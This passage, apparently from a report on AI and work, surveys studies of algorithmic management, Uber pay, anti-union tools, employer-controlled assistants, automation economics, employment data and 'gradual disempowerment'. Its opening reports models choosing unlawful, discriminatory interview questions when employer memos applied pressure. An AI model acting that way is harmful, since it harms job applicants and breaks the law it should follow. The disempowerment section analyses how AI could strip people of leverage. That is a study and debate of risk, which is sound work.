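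When given only details of the job, every model chose unlawful questions less than 7 per cent of the time. The researchers then added memos that put pressure on the model, such as a company policy listing personal matters that interviewers had to assess. Under that policy, the unlawful share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices rose from zero to 63 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking at random. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase under any of the memos. Another memo said that the company's insurer required candidates without existing medical conditions. Under that memo, the unlawful share fell with each of four successive OpenAI models, from 41.7 per cent to 28.6, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent, so developers can evidently make models much better at resisting an employer.

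Human personnel staff also gave in to the pressure. Their figure rose from 1.2 to 11.6 per cent under the company policy, though half the models did worse. A reminder naming the relevant laws cut the staff's figure to 1.9 per cent, and cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across all four memos from 36.9 to 1.2 per cent. However, the employer decides whether to include such a reminder, and the applicant never sees the prompt.

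The model in *HireWatch* had a law to follow, but a model that strictly obeys employment law might still give Joan eight hours a week. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice left entirely to the manager's judgement. In the study, 800 people and 21 models acted as managers and assigned tasks either to an AI system or to a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task.

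People treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth about 3.5 points of the worker's enjoyment, on a scale that ran up to 100, when the task's importance was unspecified, and 6.1 points when the stakes were high. Nineteen of the 21 models gave accuracy even more weight than people did when the stakes were high, and for five, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy. When the stakes were low, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did.

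No employer had told these models what to value, so the results show their default preferences. But someone still has to tell them how high the stakes are, and an employer that describes every task as vital could get most of these models to disregard what its staff enjoy without explicitly instructing them to.

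## Employers as principals: monitoring and managing workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. Ann Taylor's scheduler was one example, and a program that grades phone calls is another. Some systems use AI and many don't, but in all of them the employer decides what to record about its staff and what to do with the results.

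In a warehouse with a pace target, a hand-held scanner logs every item a worker picks and the time of each pick. Software turns the log into an hourly rate and compares it with the target. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouses, notes that warehouse software routinely calculates both productivity rates and people's pace in real time. If the target is 100 items an hour and someone picks 540 in six hours, their rate is 90, and they may appear on a manager's list of people who have fallen behind. The log does not show whether they were chatting or clearing a burst carton of shampoo off the floor. A worker with a good excuse needs a manager who will listen and has the authority to correct the record.

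### How Uber sets drivers' pay

A gig company can also use software to set the pay for each job. Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The calculation uses the location, the time, the chance of cancellation, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

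Uber drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and the company forbids them to ask. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers who had used data-protection law to demand their records. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. They did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp.

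Uber had said that its average share was stable, and the records showed that it was still 25 per cent. But Uber now took a bigger share of expensive fares. If it keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 instead of the £12.50 it would get from a flat 25 per cent. Binns and colleagues calculated that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip, although the earlier figure includes the worst of the pandemic.

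Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, counting the time they spent waiting for jobs. Excluding that time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the drop came from longer waits. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers on the road cost it little. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

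The study cannot show how much of this the new pricing caused. Some drivers blamed a recruitment drive, and people who volunteer their records to a campaigning group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The study has stronger evidence that the pay patterns drivers had spent years learning no longer held. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 was useless at predicting pay in 2023, but models trained after the change worked well, so pay still followed patterns, though different ones.

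### How common it is

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu. According to the OECD's summary, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The gap was wider for tools that evaluate people, such as software that sets targets or sanctions poor work. Ninety per cent of American managers said their firm had these, compared with 35 per cent in the European countries and 11 per cent in Japan.

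A firm counts towards the 90 per cent if it has even one tool, such as a simple program for allocating shifts, and that tool may affect only a few of its staff. The figure therefore does not show that an algorithm manages 90 per cent of American workers.

Surveys of workers give lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre questioned 70,316 people across the European Union in 2024 and 2025 (Social Europe, *The Algorithmic Workplace*). Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically set the working hours of 24 per cent of workers and allocated tasks to 21 per cent. Automatic monitoring of working hours was more common, at 37 per cent, while cameras monitored the activities of 14 per cent. Only 2 per cent worked under strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. The European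 Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites other European estimates of 14.5 to 51.3 per cent, and warns that the surveys asked different people different questions.

### Effects on pace, injuries and stress

Some workers prefer software to a boss. In 2019, researchers ran a field experiment on 50 workers who collected goods in a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Software wrote all the lists of items to collect, but half the workers received theirs from a manager and half by scanning a barcode. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the barcode group was 15.6 to 17.9 per cent more productive and thought the process fairer. A second field experiment gave similar results.

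Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But it varied only what workers believed about the source of their work. Nobody faced a new pace target or penalty. The workers earned an hourly rate, so Alibaba got more work for the same wages. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports another result that employers might welcome, though it describes earlier experiments as contradictory.

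Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries such as sprains, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Robots do much of the heavy lifting and walking. Workers beside them described less exhausting days, but more repetitive work and, in some cases, a pick rate two to three times as high. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the faster pace.

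Amazon could perhaps have chosen a slower pace of work. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) describes a survey of 1,450 warehouse workers at Amazon and 450 at Walmart. Those in Amazon's fulfilment centres reported more intense work, lower wages and more safety problems than those in comparable jobs at Walmart. The researchers think the likely reason is that Amazon competes on fast delivery and Walmart on low prices. A survey cannot prove that, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the payer claim, because two companies that both want profit can set very different targets for their staff.

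In a survey of American workers by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), those under heavier electronic monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at unsafe speeds and more injuries. The differences remained after statistical adjustment, but employers may monitor most closely where the work was already fast and dangerous.

The same software may also do less harm in some countries than in others. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the European Commission's survey, links some forms of monitoring and algorithmic management to less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern Europe. In western Europe, job quality was generally no worse where these systems were used. The paper attributes the difference to labour-market institutions. That is plausible, though the two regions differ in other ways too. If the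 explanation is right, outsiders' leverage can change how an employer's software affects workers, as Kasy's argument allows.

Employers sometimes have their own reasons to be open about how their software manages workers. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) found that personnel practices helped gig workers' performance least where software controlled the work but was hard to interpret, and helped more where the rules were clear and correctable. The study was not an experiment, but its result is consistent with the findings from the British call centres, where workers minded the software less if they could challenge a score.

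### Supervision before AI

Employers supervised people long before AI. A firm that pays for an hour's work can reasonably check that someone did it, and careless work that goes unnoticed also hurts colleagues. Human supervisors also have favourites. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites research finding that some women who do gig work feel safer because the platform tracks them. Critics of software that monitors workers on the employer's behalf therefore have to show that it does something worse than an ordinary supervisor would.

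Software can monitor far more work than a supervisor can. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff who each take 50 five-minute calls a day. A supervisor would need about 52 eight-hour days to listen to one day's calls, so supervisors used to sample a few. Software can score them all, so the employer now has a record of every bad call a worker has, including those a supervisor would have missed.

AI also extends what an employer can measure. Older systems counted items, minutes and keystrokes. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) points out that language models make it possible to include peer feedback, team climate and the quality of people's communication. An employer can therefore score things that supervisors used to judge by impression, such as whether someone sounds enthusiastic in meetings. The scores may be no more accurate than those impressions, but they make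 it easier to rank people.

Opacity affects managers as well. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 27 per cent reported trouble following the tools' logic and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A worker who appeals a score may reach a manager who cannot explain it either. Complicated rules can cause the same problem without AI, as they do for Uber's drivers, but it is harder to avoid with a large neural network.

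Monitoring can go too far even when supervision is legitimate in itself and workers have agreed to it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about software that detects unapproved AI tools on staff computers, notes that employees can rarely consent freely, and that France's data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

### Resisting unions

Employers can also use digital tools to stop workers from gaining a say over the software. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including news reports, legal filings, organisers' accounts and coverage of leaked company papers. It sorts the uses of technology that recurred in all three campaigns into four tactics.

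| Tactic | What the employer does | Example | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watches workers to find or predict organising | Amazon ranked its Whole Foods shops by their risk of unionising | A predictive tool |
| Spacing | Makes it hard for workers to talk to one another | Amazon moved suspected organisers apart | Press reports point to an AI camera system introduced for pandemic distancing |
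| Screaming | Floods workers with anti-union messages | Amazon sent notifications through its staff app, some in the middle of the night | None reported |
| Scabbing | Replaces the work of strikers or organisers | Amazon hired drivers through its gig-work app during a strike | None reported |

AI plays a small part in this evidence, most of which involves text messages, emails, scheduling programs and other ordinary software. During a strike by graduate workers at Boston University, a leaked email from administrators suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments. The university denied any plan to replace strikers, and Reiber and colleagues found no sign that it had used AI in this way.

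Prediction is probably where AI could matter most. The Whole Foods tool, which leaked in 2020, drew on records such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. A language model that measures "team climate" could also draw on what employees write to each other. An employer could use that measure to help an unhappy team or to predict where a union might form.

Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' perspective, and Reiber helped to organise the Boston campaign. Their study is good evidence that these tactics exist, but it cannot show how common they are or how often they work. EPRS also reports that unionised workplaces often have more algorithmic management, so it does not always go with weak unions.

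A simple online form may be the study's most revealing example. Boston University first planned to have academic advisers and administrators report which graduate workers were on strike. After protests, it instead required the workers to confirm on a weekly form that they had worked, or lose their pay. A sympathetic adviser could have deliberately not reported a striker, but the form removed that possibility. Human supervisors are imperfect agents of their employers, which sometimes benefits workers. Software that follows the employer's instructions more closely is better aligned with the employer, and can leave workers worse off as a result.

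### When a worker asks the employer's assistant

Many employees now have an AI assistant that their employer chose. Nearly 70 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Copilot works inside programs such as Word and Outlook and can draw on the company's files, emails and meeting transcripts.

Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, argue that firms should choose the values of such assistants deliberately. They say every assistant has a "perspective", meaning a tendency to answer in line with certain values, which comes from its training data and its developer's choices. Employees may trust the assistant too readily, so its perspective can spread through a company with little scrutiny. They propose three strategies:

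- A *supportive* assistant reinforces the firm's mission and rules. It might help a manager set tight deadlines while warning about burnout. The danger is that it makes the leadership's view look better justified than it is, and discourages staff from objecting.
- An *adversarial* assistant challenges how people apply the firm's values, without rejecting the values themselves. It could raise an employee's worry as if from a third party, but employees might then get out of the habit of speaking up.
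- A *diverse* assistant sets out the views of several groups, such as investors, customers and staff. It may leave people unable to decide, or give managers an excuse for a bad decision.

They recommend supportive assistants for well-established firms with strong ethical governance, adversarial ones for firms that want change, and diverse ones where the stakes are high and people legitimately disagree.

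Suppose Joan asks the retailer's assistant why she gets only eight hours a week. A supportive assistant would explain the scheduling policy and perhaps suggest ways to sell more. An adversarial one might ask her manager whether eight hours fits the company's promise to look after its staff. A diverse one would set out her interests alongside those of the shareholders and the strongest sellers. Joan would probably do better with either of the last two, but the retailer chooses the strategy, and in the paper she has no say in that choice. All three strategies treat the firm as the principal, even when the assistant challenges its decisions.

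In practice, the retailer may not choose the assistant's perspective. Broestl and colleagues observe that firms usually deploy these assistants with little or no modification, and may not know what perspective the assistants have. Joan might then get a frank answer about her rights because the retailer had not thought to prevent it.

Models can also favour efficiency over workers' rights without prompting from an employer. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, put 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots. The researchers judged 11.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contrary to the declaration, and its rate was highest on the article that covers fair pay, working conditions and trade unions. All four chatbots tended to treat work as something to optimise. Some answers put productivity scores ahead of equal pay or accepted the suspension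 of union rights in a crisis. The percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers wrote half the questions to bring out such answers and then helped to grade the responses. The models tested are also about a year old.

Even if the assistant answered frankly, the conversation would not be private. Microsoft tells companies that its audit log captures staff prompts and the assistant's responses, and that they can use its audit tools in internal investigations. According to Microsoft's training material, a company that already has auditing switched on needs no extra set-up, and the system keeps the logs for 180 days by default. Logging is a reasonable precaution against data theft, but it would also let the retailer look up who has been asking about unpaid overtime.

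Workers have reason to be careful about discussing pay. The law firm Parsons Behle describes the case of Daniela Melendez, an administrative assistant at Autofit who told a colleague her hourly wage. The colleague demanded equal pay from management, and just over two weeks later Autofit fired Melendez. American law generally protects such conversations, but Melendez had already lost her job by the time a judge considered the case. An AI assistant could explain that protection to Joan accurately and still leave her employer a record that she had asked.

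### The people who rate AI's answers

The raters in preference training are also workers, and they have to apply their client's guidelines. Suppose a rater sees two replies to an employee's question about unpaid overtime. One refers the employee to the personnel department, as the employer's instructions require, and the other explains how to make a claim. Under guidelines that favour following the employer's instructions, even a rater who prefers the second reply should choose the first. Raters' own tastes can affect their choices where the guidelines are vague, but it is misleading to say a model trained this way has learned "human values", as if the raters had been free to express their own.

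Data workers' conditions first drew wide attention in January 2023, when Time magazine reported on Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Their labels helped build a filter for harmful text, which is a different job from ranking a chatbot's answers. That May, more than 150 data workers and content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union.

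American raters earn more, but they have had similar disputes. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the contractor GlobalLogic paid people who rated the answers of Google's Gemini a starting wage of $16 an hour, or $21 for more specialised work. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions.

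Raters who work remotely may also be under close algorithmic management. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, two EU agencies, surveyed people in Europe who do professional work through online platforms, a broader group than raters. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half said it monitored their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Workers who never meet are hard to organise even without such monitoring, and developers can already use AI models for some of the rating.

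## Employers as principals: replacing workers

Besides deciding how closely to monitor its staff, an employer can choose between AI that helps its workers and AI that replaces them, such as a model that does a rater's job. Some economists argue that firms choose replacement too often, even where helping workers would be worth more to society.

Suppose the clothing retailer also makes trousers to measure. Each pair takes $20 worth of a cutter's time and $20 worth of a stitcher's. A machine could do the cutting for $19, which would save the retailer $1 a pair. Or the retailer could spend $1 a pair on software that helps the cutter get a better fit, and sell each pair for $4 more. The software creates $3 of value, but suppose the cutter, who is now more useful, bargains for $2.50 of it. The retailer would keep only 50 cents a pair, less than the $1 it would save with the machine, so it buys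 the machine.

The machine is worth having for society only if the cutter soon finds other work that produces at least $19 in the same time, but the retailer has no reason to check whether that happens.

### How automation affects the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks that either people or machines can do. Imagine the tasks in a line one unit long, with the easiest to automate at the start and the hardest at the end, which is called N. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model,

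wage bill = Y × (N − I),

where Y is the value that the economy produces. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60 per cent of all income.

Automation raises I, say to 0.5, which displaces workers from some tasks and cuts their share to 50 per cent. But firms automate because machines are cheaper, so automation also raises productivity and Y. In this example, total pay rises only if Y grows by more than 20 per cent. Inventing new tasks that people do better than machines raises N, which increases both Y and the workers' share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement.

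Machines that are just good enough to replace people but save little money are therefore a greater danger to workers than highly productive ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call them "so-so technologies" and give the example of automated customer service. The $19 cutting machine is another example. If the retailer sells 100 pairs a week and passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls from $40 to $39 (ignoring cloth and rent). Orders might rise to 105, in which case the stitchers would earn $2,100 a week, compared with the $4,000 that cutters and stitchers together earned before.

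A machine that cuts a pair of trousers for $5 displaces the same cutter, but the price can fall to $25. If orders more than double, the retailer pays more in wages than before, all of it to stitchers. If customers don't want that many trousers, they still save $15 a pair, compared with $1 with the $19 machine, and can spend the savings on things that other people make.

The same forces acted on a larger scale in American farming. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped to cut labour's share of farm income from 33 to 17 per cent. Demand for labour across the economy still grew, because factories expanded and created new kinds of job.

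Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this balance has since worsened:

| Average effect on US pay per head, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement by automation | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement through new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth in total pay per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

They inferred displacement and new tasks from changes in labour's share of each industry's income. If the share fell by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted the fall as displacement. If it rose, they counted the rise as new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if employers paid less because unions had grown weaker, the table would show that as automation.

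### Whether anyone chooses the direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that technology has no fixed course, and that people with money and influence choose which machines to develop according to their own interests and idea of progress. They say higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable to the employer and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. In Britain, real wages grew little during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution and rose later, when industries such as the railways created new work and workers had gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to aim for machines that are useful to people rather than machines that match human intelligence.

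Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, calls the pursuit of human-like machines the "Turing trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In a 2022 essay, he imagines that an ancient Greek inventor had automated every job of the time. Nobody would have had to work, but people would still have had only clay pots, tunics and carts. Most of the progress since then has come from doing things no unaided person could. Brynjolfsson also thinks that once a machine can imitate workers, they lose the bargaining power that came from being indispensable and depend on the machine's owner for a share of what is produced. He argues that researchers, firms and governments all have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

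One objection to both arguments is that competition passes savings on to consumers, who are mostly workers themselves. This is a good defence of the $5 machine but a weaker one of the $19 machine, which saves customers at most $1 for each $20 of pay the cutter loses. If the cutter's next job pays $15 for the same time, the cutter and customers together are at least $4 worse off, so the cutter's loss is not just a transfer to customers.

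It is also hard to tell in advance whether a product will help workers or replace them. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about it, so it clearly seems to help programmers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied its effect on hiring at 5,414 multinational companies. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Companies that bought Copilot early were already hiring more people, so comparing them with the rest would have been misleading. The study therefore used the dates when each company was due to review its existing contract with GitHub. The companies and GitHub had set these dates before Copilot existed, and companies found it easier to buy the tool during a review.

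A year after their budget reviews, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. If Copilot explains the whole difference, it cut quarterly hiring by 29 per cent at the companies that bought it because of a review, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The companies did not dismiss more people. The reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, so the reviews alone are less likely to explain the result.

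Experiments have often found that such tools help beginners most with individual tasks, yet these companies hired fewer beginners. A tool can also help one worker at another's expense. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that technology can lower experts' pay by letting more people do expert work. Acemoglu and Johnson may still be right that people choose technology's direction, but a company that buys an "assistant" may not know whether it will help workers or replace them until its hiring changes.

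### What workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs on how much they wanted an AI system to do each one completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do the tasks.

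Workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, giving them an average rating above 3. The most common reason, given in 69 per cent of responses at least moderately in favour, was to free up time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied a lot between sectors. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks, and several said they would accept help with scheduling or other routine work but not with creating anything.

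Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match these tasks to the products of companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. They found that 41.0 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate, and describe this as a critical mismatch. The other 59 per cent were with tasks that workers wanted to automate. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between tasks that workers wanted automated and those they did not, or between tasks that AI could and could not yet do well. Y Combinator therefore seems to invest with little regard to workers' wishes, rather than against them. It funds young companies, so large employers' own AI projects may look different.

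The survey may overstate how much workers would welcome the result. A bookkeeper who wants AI to enter the invoices probably hopes to spend the time saved advising clients. But the employer decides whether that happens, and it may need fewer bookkeepers if there is not enough advising to fill the day.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

American payroll records show no general loss of jobs to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Employment in the sample had risen by about 6 per cent overall since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

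People aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19 per cent below where it would be had it kept pace. Experienced workers show no similar gap. As in the Copilot study, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. As Brynjolfsson's Turing trap would predict, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

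Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also wider in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms, than in national surveys. In national survey data, the Dallas Fed found that young workers in the most exposed occupations fell only slightly, from 16.4 per cent of employment in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025.

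Scandinavian studies have mostly found no effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently from similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. In Norway, researchers who analysed records of all employees up to March 2025 found no solid evidence that AI had displaced workers aged 22 to 25, according to the university NTNU.

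Differences between the studies may explain why Copilot cut junior hiring while chatbots had no measurable effect in Denmark. The Danish data end in December 2024, when the tools were weaker, and cover occupations from teaching to law, whereas Raymond and Dillon studied one tool built for one kind of work. The Danish study also compares workplaces that chose to encourage chatbots with those that did not. If the workplaces that encouraged them would have grown faster without chatbots, as American buyers of Copilot were already doing, the comparison could hide some harm. Humlum and Vestergaard checked that the two groups were comparable before ChatGPT, but the American study relies less on such a comparison and is the better evidence on junior programmers.

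The Danish survey also found reinstatement on a small scale. Chatbots had led to new tasks, such as checking AI output, for about 8 per cent of users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools and about 17 per cent of those whose employers actively supported their use. Larger effects may take years to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that established firms shed work quickly, while much new work comes from firms that do not exist yet. In the United States, firms founded in 1978 or later, around the time of the first mass-market personal computers, provided 42 per cent of payroll jobs by 1998.

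Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, found no clear difference in job losses or in jobs at new workplaces between American industries more and less exposed to AI, up to early 2026. They acknowledge that this result is ambiguous. In their model, AI that spreads over seven years reduces paid hours by only about a quarter of 1 per cent at the lowest point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in payroll statistics.

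Pay has changed in subtler ways. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) used American earnings data up to June 2026 to compare the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Before ChatGPT, each additional year of education was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher pay in the exposed occupations. That premium has since fallen by about half a percentage point relative to the less exposed occupations. An additional year of experience became worth slightly more for people early in their careers and slightly less for those with 25 years of experience. They argue that AI supplies knowledge people would otherwise learn from books, which makes judgement gained in practice more valuable, but that some old routines are now obsolete. If they are right, young workers are losing the first jobs that would have given them the experience employers increasingly reward.

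### Labour's share of American income

American workers' share of what the economy produces fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9 per cent in the second, the lowest in a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series that began in 1947, according to GDN Online. By September, Fortune (2026) was reporting 52.8 per cent. The Tax Foundation put employees' pay and benefits alone at 50.4 per cent of gross domestic income in the second quarter. The remainder includes profit, but also the earnings of self-employed people and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

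Productivity is growing. In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.3 per cent, according to Fortune. Pay rose by 2.6 per cent, but inflation cancelled out the gain.

The task model predicts a falling labour share alongside rising productivity when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. But the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and GDN Online attributes the decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) adds that workers' bargaining position has worsened since the labour shortages of the pandemic. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the divergence largely predate the AI boom.

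AI could lower labour's share of income without replacing anybody. Suppose workers receive $53 of every $100 the economy produces, and chip makers then earn another $2 in profit from selling to data centres. Workers still receive $53, but out of $102, so their share drops to 52 per cent. To blame a fall on replacement, researchers would have to show that labour's share fell most in the industries where AI took over people's work. Esposito and Zhang looked for a similar pattern in jobs and did not find one.

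### If employers no longer need workers

Workers who lose their jobs also lose the power to withhold work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers, who can strike or leave, and customers, who get most of their money from working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, every firm and ministry has a reason to use it, and people gradually lose their leverage even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

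Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar. It could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The argument also goes further than the payer claim, because the owners could eventually lose control too. A company whose managers check every decision its AI makes may lose business to one whose managers do not.

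The argument's central premise is that people's power depends on their being needed. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most do no paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. Norway, which remained a democracy after it discovered oil, is another. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both cases involve countries that still need most of their adults to work, and that Norway's democratic institutions were already strong. These cases suggest that rights can survive some loss of economic importance, but no country has yet experienced a nearly total loss.

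The argument also assumes that AI will take over nearly all work, including new kinds of work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks help workers because people do them better than machines. If AI were better at the new tasks too, creating more of them would not help. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's long-run share settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks for people fully offset automation, and at about 40 per cent if there are no new tasks. Employers would still need a lot of human labour even at the lower figure, so Kulveit and colleagues have to assume much more complete automation than the simulation does.

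Nothing in the employment data up to 2026 comes close to that, but the data cannot rule it out. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. They also write that labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, but the official series, which uses a different measure, shows a long decline. Their argument requires only the weaker claim that the economy has always depended heavily on human work, which is still true.

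Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion also depends on people failing to stop the process while they still can. People whose labour loses value can still vote, and could use their votes to tax or restrict automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. This is plausible, but disempowerment would then depend on how quickly each side acts, and their paper doesn't estimate how likely it is.

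Workers can lose bargaining power long before they lose their jobs. Once the $19 cutting machine is on the market, the retailer can credibly threaten to buy it unless the cutter accepts $18. If the cutter accepts, the retailer never buys the machine and employment does not change. American payroll data show no such effect on base pay so far. The Danish study might not detect it, because a threat that held down everyone's pay would affect chatbot users and non-users alike.

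## Whether the word "alignment" hides conflicts of interest

When a cutter accepts lower pay because a machine could do the job, or Joan loses hours to a scheduler, one group gains at another's expense. The concealment claim is that talk of aligning AI with "human values" makes such conflicts harder to see, because it presents the dangers of AI as a problem between humans and machines. Critics can mean three different things by this, and each needs its own evidence.

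| Version | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Definitions refer to "our" values without saying whose | Vague definitions, and people who draw false conclusions from them |
| Misdescription | Companies and researchers present harms that follow from a firm's goals as engineering errors | Cases where the firm got what it wanted and somebody still called the result a malfunction |
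| Function | The language wins firms trust, talented staff or favourable rules | Gains that firms would not have made by describing the same work in other words |

Each of these versions could be true even if nobody set out to deceive. Showing intent to deceive would require separate evidence of motives, such as internal documents.

### Whose values count as "ours"

Korinek and Balwit compared how several well-known writers defined alignment, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Brian Christian, who wrote the popular book *The Alignment Problem*; and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic.

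| Writer | Definition or description | Whose goals or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2018) | The AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do" | The operator, H |
| Christiano, elsewhere in 2018 | "aligning AI systems with human interests" | Humans, without saying which |
| Russell (2019) | Not giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own" | "Our", undefined |
| Christian (2020) | Models that "capture our norms and values" and "do what we want" | "We", undefined |
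| Hubinger (2020) | The AI takes no actions that "we would judge to be bad" or catastrophic | "We", undefined |

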